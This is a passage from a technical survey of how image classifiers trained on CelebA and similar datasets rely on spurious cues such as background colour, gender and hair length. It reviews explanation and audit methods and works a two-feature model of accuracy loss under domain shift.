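A simpler approach is to cover the person or the background. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, did this with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and OpenImages. Gender was the label to predict here, and the background was a possible spurious feature. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random picture of a woman as more "female" than a random picture of a man, so 50% is chance. The results on COCO were:

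| What the network could see | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Person only, background black | 92.7% |
| Background, with the person's silhouette blanked out | 79.6% |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Silhouette only, on black | 74.8% |
| Average colour of the picture (three numbers) | 58.0% |

The background contains a good deal of information about gender, and average colour alone predicts gender better than chance. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups. The silhouette is informative by itself, so part of the 79.6% comes from the shape of the hole. The rectangle gives a cleaner estimate of what the background contributes, although its size also reveals a little.

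Meister and colleagues trained a new network for each version of the pictures, so their results show what a network could learn from the background, but not what a network given the whole picture uses. Removing the background lowered performance by only 0.7 points, because the person carries nearly all the same information. On CelebA, the same experiment could be an easy first step. If a network trained on the background strips alone cannot predict "Smiling" better than chance, an ordinary classifier is unlikely to have learned that cue.

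### Adding noise

Noise can test a finished classifier without replacing the background. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected RIVAL10, about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with a mask for each object. They added random noise to the object or to the background at seven strengths. If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

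$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average accuracy, so the value lies between −1 and 1. A negative value means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does. For example, accuracies of 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object give 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33.

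Moayeri and colleagues found that ResNets were on average less sensitive to the object, relative to the background, after training on images altered to fool them. Sensitivity also varied by class. In pictures of ships, several networks were often more sensitive to noise on the background than on the ship, and the pictures where this happened contained water and coastlines.

Noise is a poor test of dependence on background colour, however. It raises or lowers each pixel value at random, so the average colour barely changes. Over the 4,000 or so background pixels of a CelebA crop, even the strongest noise in RIVAL10 would shift the average by only about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, although limiting pixel values to the valid range would also push very dark and very bright backgrounds towards grey. A classifier that uses only the average colour could therefore be almost unaffected by the noise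 while depending heavily on the background.

### Concept audits

Another approach looks for possible shortcuts in the dataset before testing any classifier. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the internal representation of an image as a short list of active "concepts" that people can often recognise. It sorts the concepts for each class by covering the region where a concept appears, or showing only that region, and measuring how well a separate vision model still matches the picture to the class name. Concepts that matter for recognition are target concepts, and the others are context. A context concept counts as a bias if its average strength in the class is more than one standard deviation above that of the other context concepts. In ImageNet, for example, about 75% of the pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach.

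ConceptScope recovered the link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds without using the background labels. That would be useful for CelebA, which has no background labels. But ConceptScope audits the dataset, and a classifier may rely on a weak correlation in the data or make no use of a strong one. It also detects only the concepts that its autoencoder has learned. Choi and Lim trained the autoencoder on ImageNet, so it is unlikely to have a separate concept for a particular shade of studio backdrop. The audit is therefore better for choosing which swaps to try than for measuring dependence.

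### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation starts from the classifier and asks for the smallest realistic change to an image that flips the prediction. If *f(x)* is positive for "blond", the method looks for

$$\arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \; d(x,\tilde{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\tilde{x}) < 0 \ \text{ and } \ \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{M}$$

where *d* measures the size of the change and 𝓜 is the set of realistic images, usually represented by a diffusion model. If the change that flips "blond" to "not blond" consists of a darker background, the classifier depends on the background. The user does not have to suspect the background beforehand, which is an advantage over the swap.

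Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, tested whether counterfactual explainers find a background cue known to be present. Each image in their artificial dataset shows a square on a plain background. The brightness of the square is the core feature, and the brightness of the background is correlated with it in the training data. The background covers more pixels, and a ResNet-18 trained on these images learned to rely on it. Three existing methods flipped the prediction for only 3.4%, 31.9% and 24.0% of the images. A new method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, flipped the prediction for every image and visibly changed the background.

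The older methods failed because they follow the classifier's gradient, which can be nearly flat over large regions or point towards tiny irregularities. Bender and colleagues first train a smoother copy of the classifier and follow the copy's gradient. Without the smoothing, their method flipped only 2% of the images. Not every flip is informative. Only 28% of the second method's flips also worked on a separately trained copy of the classifier, compared with 96% of the new method's, so most of the second method's flips exploited quirks of one network.

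On CelebA's blond-hair task, the new method produced some pictures with darker hair and others with altered signs of gender. These results agree with the known dependence on gender but reveal little about backgrounds. A counterfactual shows only one way to flip the prediction, so the search may never reach the background if changing the hair is enough. An absence of background changes is weak evidence of independence, especially since a method may fail to find the background even when it is the main cue.

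### Explanation maps and unsuspected cues

The most common tool is an explanation map, which colours each pixel by its estimated influence on the prediction. Attention-IoU, a score used on CelebA, also starts from such maps. The maps can look convincing and still miss differences between classifiers. Moayeri and colleagues found that on RIVAL10, the maps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree for networks that differed widely in their sensitivity to background noise.

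Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the maps on classifiers with a planted shortcut. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. To confirm that a classifier relied on this signal, they added it to images of other classes and measured how many predictions changed to the class trained with it. This is a flip rate like the one in the background swap, and they counted a classifier as dependent if the rate was above 85%.

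They then compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the planted signal, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for two random ones. The four methods scored between 0.47 and 0.88 with the tag, but between 0.13 and 0.35 with the blurred background, even though the classifiers depended on the blur and the test images contained it. Maps show where a classifier is sensitive, and a blur has no obvious location. The maps also often highlighted the tag for classifiers that did not use it.

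Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a classifier for use. Participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the dependent classifiers, giving them a median rating of 3 with any of three types of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. Among participants who had been told, only those who used a method that tests for a named concept clearly rejected them, with a median rating of 2.

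*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may help detect unknown spurious features. The disagreement matters for CelebA because background blur is common in portraits, and a user looking at an explanation map of a face may not think of it. A background swap can test for blur as easily as for colour, by pasting each person onto sharp and blurred copies of the same background, but only if someone thinks to try it.

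## What do classifiers trained on CelebA depend on?

Classifiers trained on CelebA depend on hair length, signs of gender and facial features that accompany the attribute they should recognise. It is much less clear whether they also depend on the background. Most methods used on these classifiers either leave out the background or cannot separate two features that lie in the same place. The most detailed study uses explanation maps, which are poor at revealing diffuse cues such as blur but better suited to parts of the face.

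### Attention-IoU and its test on Waterbirds

*Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much two explanation maps overlap. The maps come from GradCAM, which weights each channel of a network's last convolutional layer by how strongly it affects the output, then adds the channels together. For a ResNet and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the resulting map has only 7 by 7 cells.

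Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be two such maps, or one map and a mask that marks a region such as the hair. Dividing each by the sum of its values gives M̂₁ and M̂₂, and the score is

$$\text{Attention-IoU}(M_1, M_2) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (\hat{M}_1)_{ij}\,(\hat{M}_2)_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \left(\frac{(\hat{M}_1)_{ij} + (\hat{M}_2)_{ij}}{2}\right)^2}$$

where *i* and *j* run over the cells of the grid. The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap at all. Serianni and colleagues average it over many pictures. They call the result a mask score when they compare a map with a marked region, and a heatmap score when they compare the maps for two attributes.

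A middling mask score is ambiguous. Suppose a bird fills a quarter of the picture. A map spread evenly over a quarter of the bird and a map spread evenly over the whole picture both score 0.57 against the bird's mask. The background mask distinguishes them, because the first map scores 0 against it and the second scores 0.92.

Serianni and colleagues checked the score on Waterbirds by varying the share of training pictures in which the background matched the bird. In the test pictures, the background matched the bird half the time. As the training share rose from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21% and the mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, while the score for the background rose. These results are averages over 20 ResNet-18s. EfficientNetV2-S, a different type of network, showed a very similar pattern.

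The score therefore changes in the right direction when dependence on a background is known to grow. Accuracy fell by about three-quarters and the mask score by about two-fifths, so Serianni and colleagues are too generous in describing the two declines as almost exactly proportional. Waterbirds is also an easy case for the method, because the core and spurious features occupy separate regions.

### Overlap with the "Male" map on CelebA

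For CelebA, Serianni and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-50s on 70% of the 30,000 images in CelebAMask-HQ and averaged the results. They left out the masks for the background, skin and clothing because these regions are large and not localised. The study therefore does not measure whether the classifiers use the background, although the Waterbirds test used a background mask.

Across the 17 attributes with a directly matching mask, such as the mouth for "Wearing_Lipstick", the mask score was not strongly related to worst-group accuracy, unlike on Waterbirds. "Wearing_Lipstick" had a fairly high worst-group accuracy but a low mask score, because its map covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth. The comparison excludes groups with less than 1% of the test pictures, so it may leave out blond men, who make up about 0.9% of CelebA.

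The heatmap scores compare each attribute's map with the map for "Male". The table also gives the Matthews correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes/no variables, between the networks' predictions for the attribute and for "Male", ignoring its sign:

| Attribute | Correlation with "Male" predictions | Overlap with the "Male" map |
|---|---|---|
| "Wearing_Lipstick" | 0.88 | 0.94 |
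| "Mustache" | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| "Eyeglasses" | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| "Blond_Hair" | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| "Wavy_Hair" | 0.37 | 0.65 |

The lowest overlap of any attribute was 0.63, for "Black_Hair", and the 0.72 for blond hair is in the lower half of the observed range. Even weakly related attributes overlap a good deal because the faces in all these maps are in roughly the same position.

Attributes more strongly correlated with "Male" generally had more similar maps, but eyeglasses did not fit the trend. Serianni and colleagues suspected that the networks used different features in the same place. To check, they trained one set of networks to predict "Male" from pictures of people with glasses and another from pictures of people without. The "Male" map covered the eyes when there were no glasses and moved to the mouth when there were. The glasses had hidden the signs of gender around the eyes, so the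 overlap between the "Male" and eyeglasses maps came from two separate features in the same region.

Moustaches gave a different result. The overlap with the "Male" map was 0.94 for women, whose pictures almost never show a moustache, 0.84 for men with a moustache and 0.82 for men without one. Serianni and colleagues conclude that the networks rely largely on signs of gender to rule out a moustache on a woman and use other evidence for men. This fits the labels, since knowing that someone is a woman almost determines the moustache label, while knowing that someone is a man does not. However, the eyeglasses result is a reason for caution, because a moustache also lies close to several signs of gender.

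### Is there a hidden confounder behind blond hair?

Blond and wavy hair lie in the same region and are about equally correlated with "Male", yet the map for blond hair resembles the "Male" map more. The two hair maps differ mainly around the eyes and nose, where the map for blond hair is stronger. Serianni and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that the labels for wavy hair are less consistent, which could make its maps less reliable. The networks did predict wavy hair less well (a normalised average precision of 0.80, against 0.96 for blond hair). The other is that an unlabelled third feature might be linked to both blond hair and gender.

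They tested the second explanation by changing the training data. For each attribute, they selected subsets of pictures in which its correlation with "Male" ranged from −0.5 to −0.1, keeping the number of pictures constant. Based on the group sizes, the correlation between "Blond_Hair" and "Male" in CelebA's official training set is about −0.31, so the range covers both stronger and weaker correlations. They then measured the trend with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two quantities always rise together and close to 0 if they have no consistent order.

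For wavy hair, tau was 0.785, so the overlap with the "Male" map shrank as the correlation in the training data weakened. For blond hair, tau was 0.007. Serianni and colleagues infer that the overlap for blond hair does not come from the group proportions and may come from a hidden confounder. They add that methods that rebalance the groups might therefore struggle on the blond-hair task.

The result does restrict what the confounder could be. Selecting different numbers of pictures from each group changes the correlation between blond hair and gender but not the mix of pictures within each group. Suppose long hair were more common among women than men but equally common among blond and non-blond people of the same gender. Its correlation with blond hair would then be its correlation with gender multiplied by the correlation between gender and blond hair. When the latter falls from 0.5 to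 0.1 in magnitude, the product falls to about a fifth. A feature of this kind would have produced a clear trend, so a confounder that explains the constant overlap must be correlated with blond hair among women, among men or both.

Several features of hair might qualify. *Decompose-and-Compose* reports that more than 8% of non-blond people in CelebA wear a hat or are bald, a far higher share than among blond people. *DDB* (2025) treats hair length and waviness, in addition to gender, as spurious features for blond hair. Neither paper gives separate figures for men and women, so it is unknown how much of each feature's link to blond hair remains within a gender. These features also lie mostly in the hair itself, whereas the two maps differed most around the eyes and nose.

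Eyebrow colour is a better match for that region. Fair hair often goes with fair eyebrows in both men and women, so a network could use the eyebrows to judge whether the hair is blond, and resampling by gender would not remove that link. The "Male" map is also strong around the eyes and eyebrows, perhaps because of their shape or make-up. The two maps would then overlap even if the blond-hair classifier did not use gender in that region, although this explanation is an inference.

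An explanation map shows where an image influences a classifier, but not which colour, shape or texture is responsible. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023), three explanation methods highlighted the same area around the nose for the CelebA classifiers "Pointy_Nose" and "Big_Nose", although the two respond in opposite directions to changes in the picture. Comparing the maps would suggest that the classifiers use the same feature. An unchanged map also doesn't show that a classifier still uses the same feature, because a blond-hair classifier could switch from one feature of the eyes to another without its map changing.

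The conclusion about rebalancing is also stronger than the evidence supports. In the comparison with generative classifiers, class balancing alone raised worst-group accuracy on the blond-hair task by about 18 points, so more even sampling can correct some of the errors on blond men, whether or not the maps change.

*Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024) measures how much a classifier's predictions rely on various attributes found in the pictures. An ERM classifier trained on CelebA relied heavily on such attributes to recognise blond hair, but much less to recognise non-blond hair. Retraining with the paper's method reduced this reliance for blond hair but increased it for non-blond hair.

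The background is another possible confounder. If photographers light blond people differently, or choose different backdrops for them, the difference could exist within each gender and remain after the resampling. This would be hard to see in the maps because each grid cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a cell at the edge of the head contains both hair and background. The study also did not compute the one score that might have helped.

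### Changing the picture to find the feature

Methods that alter a picture can identify a feature as well as its location. Cohen and colleagues start with a picture, use the gradient of one classifier to change it until that classifier's output drops, and then give the result to other classifiers. If *x* is the starting picture and *x′* the altered one, *f_b* the classifier that guided the change and *f*₁ another classifier, they compute

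$$\text{relative change} = \frac{f_1(x') - f_1(x)}{f_b(x') - f_b(x)}$$

For example, if altering the picture lowers the "Male" classifier's output by 0.6 and raises the "Wearing_Lipstick" classifier's output by 0.3, the relative change is 0.3 / −0.6 = −0.5. The negative sign means that the edit moved the two outputs in opposite directions.

Cohen and colleagues applied this to a published network that predicts CelebA's 40 attributes, using 400 pictures per attribute. "Male" and "Big_Nose" were strongly correlated in both the labels and the predictions, but changing a picture to lower the "Male" output had little effect on "Big_Nose". The gender classifier hardly used nose size. A correlation in CelebA between an attribute and the background would therefore not prove that a classifier uses the background.

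The relationship between two attributes can also be asymmetric. Edits guided by the "Male" classifier changed the lipstick output, while edits guided by the lipstick classifier had less effect on the "Male" output. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the gender classifier uses lipstick as evidence and that the lipstick classifier depends mainly on lip colour.

To check that the method can detect a known dependence, they added 0.3 times the output of an "Arched_Eyebrows" classifier to a "Smiling" classifier. Edits that lowered the combined output then changed the eyebrows, while edits to the same picture using the original "Smiling" classifier did not. But none of the 40 outputs describes the background, so comparing them cannot reveal a dependence on it. Adding a classifier trained to recognise background colours would let the method test for one.

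Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, generated counterfactual pictures for a "Smiling" classifier trained on CelebA-HQ and noticed that many of the changes affected the cheeks. The classifier seemed to use high cheekbones and red cheeks as spurious signs of a smile. To test this, they photographed a person with high cheekbones who was not smiling, and the classifier labelled the photograph as smiling. Red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence further. In a similar test, frowning changed one person's predicted age from young to old, with the surroundings kept the same.

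These tests on individual people show that the effects exist but not how common they are. They also show that a spurious feature can be a consequence of the core feature in most photographs. For example, a smile usually raises the cheeks, and the classifier fails when something else makes them prominent.

The method of Jeanneret and colleagues is poorly suited to finding a background cue because it is designed to avoid background changes. After making a picture that flips the prediction, it marks the areas that changed most and restores the rest of the original image. On the standard CelebA pictures, the classifier still gave the opposite prediction for "Smiling" on more than 99% of the restored pictures. Small, mostly facial changes are therefore enough to flip the prediction, but the classifier might also respond to untested background changes.

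### Lighting, hair length and skin tone

Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, searched for spurious features without naming them in advance. They used StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic faces from lists of numbers. Changing the numbers in a particular direction might make a face older or turn the head. Their method looks for the direction along which a classifier's output changes most from one picture to the next, with a penalty for directions that resemble the attribute the classifier should recognise. People then look at the pictures generated along that direction and name what changes.

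Li and Xu trained two gender classifiers, one on CelebA and one on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 high-quality face photographs. When they also penalised directions for age, glasses, head pose and smiling, their search identified lighting as a spurious feature for the CelebA classifier, and baldness or hair length for the FFHQ classifier. They repeated the search for each classifier with two face generators and asked ten people to name the features. In three of the four combinations, the participants mostly named baldness or hair length. In the fourth, they named age most often, followed by skin tone.

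These results concern gender classifiers, so they don't show which features a blond-hair or smile classifier uses. Some effects were modest, such as a fall in the predicted probability of "male" from 1.00 to 0.90. Li and Xu acknowledge that the method doesn't separate features perfectly, since the pictures that varied in lighting also varied in beard.

Of the cues found, lighting is the closest to a background cue. A change in lighting would usually alter the face, hair and background together, so the classifier could be responding to any of them. Swapping in a brighter or darker background while keeping the light on the person the same could show whether the classifier responds to the background.

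The search can find background features that a classifier depends on. On pictures of bridges, it found that a classifier trained on everyday scenes relied on buildings in the background, a spurious feature. It found no distinct background feature for the gender classifiers, which is mild evidence that no such feature had a dominant effect. The evidence is only mild because the method returns one direction at a time and depends on which backgrounds the generator can produce.

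### Scores for regions of the face

Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, summarise GradCAM maps over a whole set of pictures by dividing each face into the 19 regions of CelebAMask-HQ. One of these regions is the background. If *G* is the map for a picture and *M_r* the mask of region *r*, the score for that region is

$$\text{IoR}_r = \frac{\sum_{h,w} (G \odot M_r)_{h,w}}{\sum_{h,w} (M_r)_{h,w}}$$

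which is the average value of the map inside the region. FaceX then averages over all pictures that contain the region, so pictures without earrings do not lower the score for earrings.

To test FaceX, Sarridis and colleagues chose training images from CelebA so that one attribute agreed with gender or age 99% of the time, then checked whether FaceX ranked the matching region near the top. Its average rank over 12 experiments was 2.25. Lipstick ranked first for both gender and age, but eyeglasses ranked sixth for gender, behind regions close to the glasses. When they made two attributes agree with the label at once, the better-ranked one averaged 1.25 and the other 6.67. They say this is because the networks preferred whichever cue was easier to learn.

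They also ranked regions for a gender classifier trained on CelebA without any planted cue. Lips came first, the necklace third, earrings sixth, skin seventh and hair eighteenth. For a classifier trained on FairFace, a dataset balanced by race and gender, earrings ranked fourth, the necklace sixth, skin seventh, lips thirteenth and hair sixteenth. The difference for lips is consistent with the strong link between lipstick and gender in CelebA.

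The tables do not report a rank for the background. A low rank would also be hard to interpret, as with the per-pixel averages in *Decompose-and-Compose*, because an average does not account for a region's size. If the background covered 30% of a picture with an average map value of 0.1, and the lips covered 1% with an average of 0.9, the lips would rank far higher, but the background would hold more than three times as much of the map's total. Hair's eighteenth place may partly reflect the same effect, since hair covers a large area. Reporting each region's share of the total alongside its average would better show how much the background contributes, and would need no new pictures or masks.

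### Evidence about background colour

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to direct evidence in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, where they look for spurious features inside a trained network. They cut pictures into patches and describe the network's internal response to each patch as a sum of a few "concepts", such as vegetation or long hair, each in a zero or positive amount. For each picture the network misclassifies, they nudge the internal response in the direction that would correct the error and check which concepts appear or disappear.

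The reasoning is that a blond man whom the classifier misses already has blond hair, so correcting the error is likely to add something else that the classifier associates with blond people. A non-blond woman whom it wrongly calls blond probably has such a feature already, and the correction removes it. For each concept *k*, the bias score is

$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_k^{\text{FN}} + E_k^{\text{FP}}\right)$$

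Here *E*^FN is the share of missed pictures in which the correction switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches the concept off. *E*^FP is the reverse for pictures that wrongly received the label. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts with a score above 0.55.

The method worked well on Waterbirds, where the background is the spurious feature. Concepts scoring above 0.55 responded mainly to patches of background, and removing these concepts from the network's internal response raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%.

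One study trained ResNet-50s on CelebA to classify blond hair, using pictures selected to strengthen the link between blond hair and gender. Its method flagged about three concepts per network. Their correlations with gender were weak, averaging 0.16 and never exceeding 0.4. One prominent concept responded to the shape and length of hair but apparently not to its colour, which supports hair length as a candidate for the hidden confounder.

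Vitry and colleagues also interpret some of the flagged concepts as the colour and darkness of the background. This suggests that a blond-hair classifier trained on CelebA can use background colour, but it doesn't show how heavily the classifier relies on it. Removing all the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%, and the background concepts may have contributed much of this gain or none of it. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 45.4% on average, with a spread of 17.9 points, so the advantage over random removal is also uncertain.

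The gain is also for groups defined by gender, not by background. It is also uncertain what the concepts represent, because their interpretation relies on inspecting the patches that activate each one most. A concept is a direction in the network's internal response and has no fixed place in the picture, so one that responds to dark backgrounds may also respond to dark hair. Such a concept would partly represent hair colour, the core feature, and removing it could make the classifier worse at recognising hair colour.

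None of these studies replaces or recolours the background of CelebA photographs and reports how the predictions change. Experiments that plant a cue in the pictures, such as the watermark in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show what a network can learn from altered data but not what it learns from the original photographs. The claim that CelebA classifiers depend on background colour therefore rests on indirect evidence. It is plausible because colour is an easy cue and the background concepts of Vitry and colleagues are consistent with it, but there is no published figure for the size of the effect. A fairly small first test could remove only the background concepts from the networks that Vitry and colleagues trained, run a background swap on the same networks, and check whether the two methods agree.

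## Why does dependence on the background lower accuracy in a new domain?

A classifier applies the weights it learned in training to images from a new domain, even if the background there no longer correlates with the label or correlates with the opposite one. A model that represents each image with two numbers shows how far accuracy can fall as a result and what the drop depends on.

### A model with two features

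Let the label *y* be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature *x_c* is normally distributed with mean *y* and variance 1. Background brightness *x_b* also has mean *y*, but its variance is only 0.25, so it is the more reliable cue in this domain. The noise in the two features is independent.

The most accurate rule compares how probable the observed numbers are under each label. For a single feature with mean *y* and variance σ², the logarithm of the ratio is

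$$\log\frac{p(x\mid y=+1)}{p(x\mid y=-1)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2x}{\sigma^2}$$

This is 2*x_c* for the core feature and 8*x_b* for the background. Because the noise is independent, the two logarithms add, and the rule predicts +1 when the sum is positive. Halving the sum does not change its sign, so the best weights are 1 and 4:

$$f = x_c + 4x_b$$

The background gets four times the weight because it has a quarter of the variance. ERM learns the same proportions with enough data. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) gives the general form for normally distributed features, in which the ERM weights are proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance times a difference between class means.

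In the training domain, the score *f* has mean 5*y* and variance 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5, so the accuracy is Φ(5/√5) = 98.7%, where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. The core feature alone would give Φ(1) = 84.1%, and the background alone Φ(2) = 97.7%.

Now suppose that the background's mean in a new domain is *m* times *y*, while everything else stays the same. The score then has mean (1 + 4*m*)*y* and still has variance 5, so

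$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+4m}{\sqrt{5}}\right)$$

| Link between background and label in the new domain | *m* | Classifier using both features | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1 | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Half as strong | 0.5 | 91.0% | 84.1% |
| None | 0 | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| Reversed | −1 | 9.0% | 84.1% |

When *m* = 0, the background is pure noise, but it still has a weight of 4 and contributes four of the score's five units of variance. The core feature is as informative as before, but the noise obscures much of its signal.

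An uninformative background can lower accuracy more than it does at *m* = 0, where the backdrops are mostly of middling brightness. If the backdrops are instead as bright or as dark as in training, but unrelated to the label, the classifier is right 98.7% of the time when the backdrop agrees with the label and 9.0% when it does not. The average is 53.9%, little better than guessing. Average accuracy is the same if everybody in the new domain stands in front of a bright backdrop.

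*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model with the same strengths, which it describes as resembling Waterbirds. The spurious feature's mean lies two standard deviations from zero and the core feature's lies one. The spurious feature agrees with the label in one group and disagrees with it in the other. The lowest error a single linear classifier can achieve on the worse group is 15.9%, and it does so only by giving the spurious feature no weight. Any weight on that feature raises the average score in one group by as much as it lowers it in the other, and adds noise in both. Separate classifiers for the two groups would each have an error of only 1.3%, but using them would require knowing which group an image belongs to.

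### The break-even point

Ignoring the background costs 14.6 points of accuracy in the training domain, so it pays only if the new domain is different enough. The two classifiers are equally accurate when (1 + 4*m*)/√5 = 1, which gives

$$m = \frac{\sqrt{5}-1}{4} \approx 0.31$$

Below this value the classifier that uses only the core feature is more accurate, and above it the background still helps.

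In an invented example, +1 stands for blond hair, the core feature is the appearance of the hair, and *x_b* is the brightness of a studio backdrop. Photographers in this example tend to put blond people in front of bright backdrops and dark-haired people in front of dark ones, a habit nobody has measured in CelebA. In phone pictures, the backdrop is whatever wall or street is behind the person. If blond people's backdrops are still brighter on average, by half the studio difference, a classifier trained on the studio pictures that uses the backdrop gets 91.0% of the phone pictures right, compared with 84.1% for one that uses only the hair. If less than 31% of the difference remains, the classifier that uses only the hair is more accurate. In a studio with the opposite habit, the classifier that uses the backdrop would get about nine pictures in ten wrong.

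Hair colour is usually easier to read than the core feature in this model, and that changes the stakes. If the core feature's mean lies *c* standard deviations from zero and the background's lies *b*, the break-even point is

$$m^* = \frac{c\left(\sqrt{c^2+b^2}-c\right)}{b^2}$$

This is always below one half. With *b* = 2 as before and *c* = 3, it is 0.45. A classifier that uses only the core feature is then right 99.9% of the time, and completely reversing the background lowers the other classifier's accuracy only to 91.7%. A background cue is therefore most harmful for attributes that are hard to see, or for pictures where the hair is ambiguous.

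The break-even point also depends on how the backgrounds change. If they stay as bright or as dark as in training but agree with the label in only some of the new pictures, then, with the original strengths, ignoring the background gives higher accuracy once agreement falls below about 84%. At that point, the average link between background and label is still 0.67 of its training strength. If every background instead fades towards medium brightness, ignoring it gives higher accuracy only once the link falls below 0.31 of its training strength.

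*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) argues that even the best possible model needs the spurious feature when the core features are noisy. It also uses a small linear example to show that removing the feature can raise the error even when the core features determine the target exactly. Removing a background cue therefore helps only if the link between background and label weakens enough in the new domain, and the training domain provides no evidence of whether it will.

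Many tests of domain generalisation do not go beyond the break-even point. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a change of domain reveals dependence on spurious features, and find that most popular benchmarks do not meet them. On those benchmarks, classifiers that do better in the training domain also tend to do better in the new one, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". The two-feature model shows the same pattern at *m* = 0.5, where the classifier that uses the background would score higher in a test.

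Average accuracy can also hide the harm. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies subsets of test images on which the pattern breaks down. In the two-feature model, if background and label agree in 90% of the new pictures, the classifier that uses the background scores 89.8% overall and looks better than the one that ignores it, but it scores only 9.0% on the pictures where background and label disagree.

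### Correlation shift and diversity shift

A reversed backdrop and a backdrop of a colour never seen in training are different kinds of change. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, a comparison of methods and datasets for generalisation, give a formula for each. They assume that the labels are equally common in both domains and that the core features determine the label in the same way. Let *z* stand for the other features, which do not determine the label, with probability *p*(*z*) in the training domain and *q*(*z*) in the new one. Let *S* be the values of *z* that occur in only one of the domains, and *T* the values that occur in both. Then

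$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Diversity shift, *D*_div, adds up the probability of the feature values that occur in only one domain. Correlation shift, *D*_cor, covers only the values that occur in both. The term |*p*(*y* | *z*) − *q*(*y* | *z*)| is the change between domains in how strongly the value *z* indicates the label *y*. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either domain.

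Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. Diversity shift does because *p* and *q* each add up to at most 1, so half their sum is at most 1. Correlation shift does because the sum over labels is at most 2 and √(*pq*) is never more than the average of *p* and *q*.

Suppose half the people in a training set are blond, 90% of the blond people stand in front of a blue backdrop, and 90% of the others stand in front of a grey one. In the new domain these shares are 10%. Each backdrop still appears in half the pictures, so no value is new and *D*_div is 0. For blue, the probability of "blond" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and that of "not blond" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the sum over labels is 1.6. Grey gives the same figure. Therefore

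$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.5\times1.6 + 0.5\times1.6) = 0.8$$

A reversed backdrop link is thus a pure correlation shift. If everybody in the new domain instead stands in front of an orange backdrop, the domains share no backdrop, so the set *T* is empty, *D*_cor is 0 and *D*_div is ½(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1. This is a pure diversity shift.

To estimate correlation shift and diversity shift from real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell which domain a labelled picture comes from and use the features it learns as *z*. They tested the method on handwritten digits coloured red or green. Reversing the link between colour and digit gave an estimated correlation shift of 0.67 and no diversity shift, whereas turning the test digits blue gave a diversity shift of 0.93 and no correlation shift. By the formula, the reversal from 10% to 90% should give 0.8, so the estimates are somewhat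 low. The method also requires pictures from the new domain, so it can't be used for a domain that is still unknown.

A correlation shift of 0.29 and a diversity shift of 0.02 have been reported for CelebA. These figures concern hair colour and gender, not backgrounds, in a specially selected subset where about 94% of blond people in the training pictures are women, compared with half in the test pictures.

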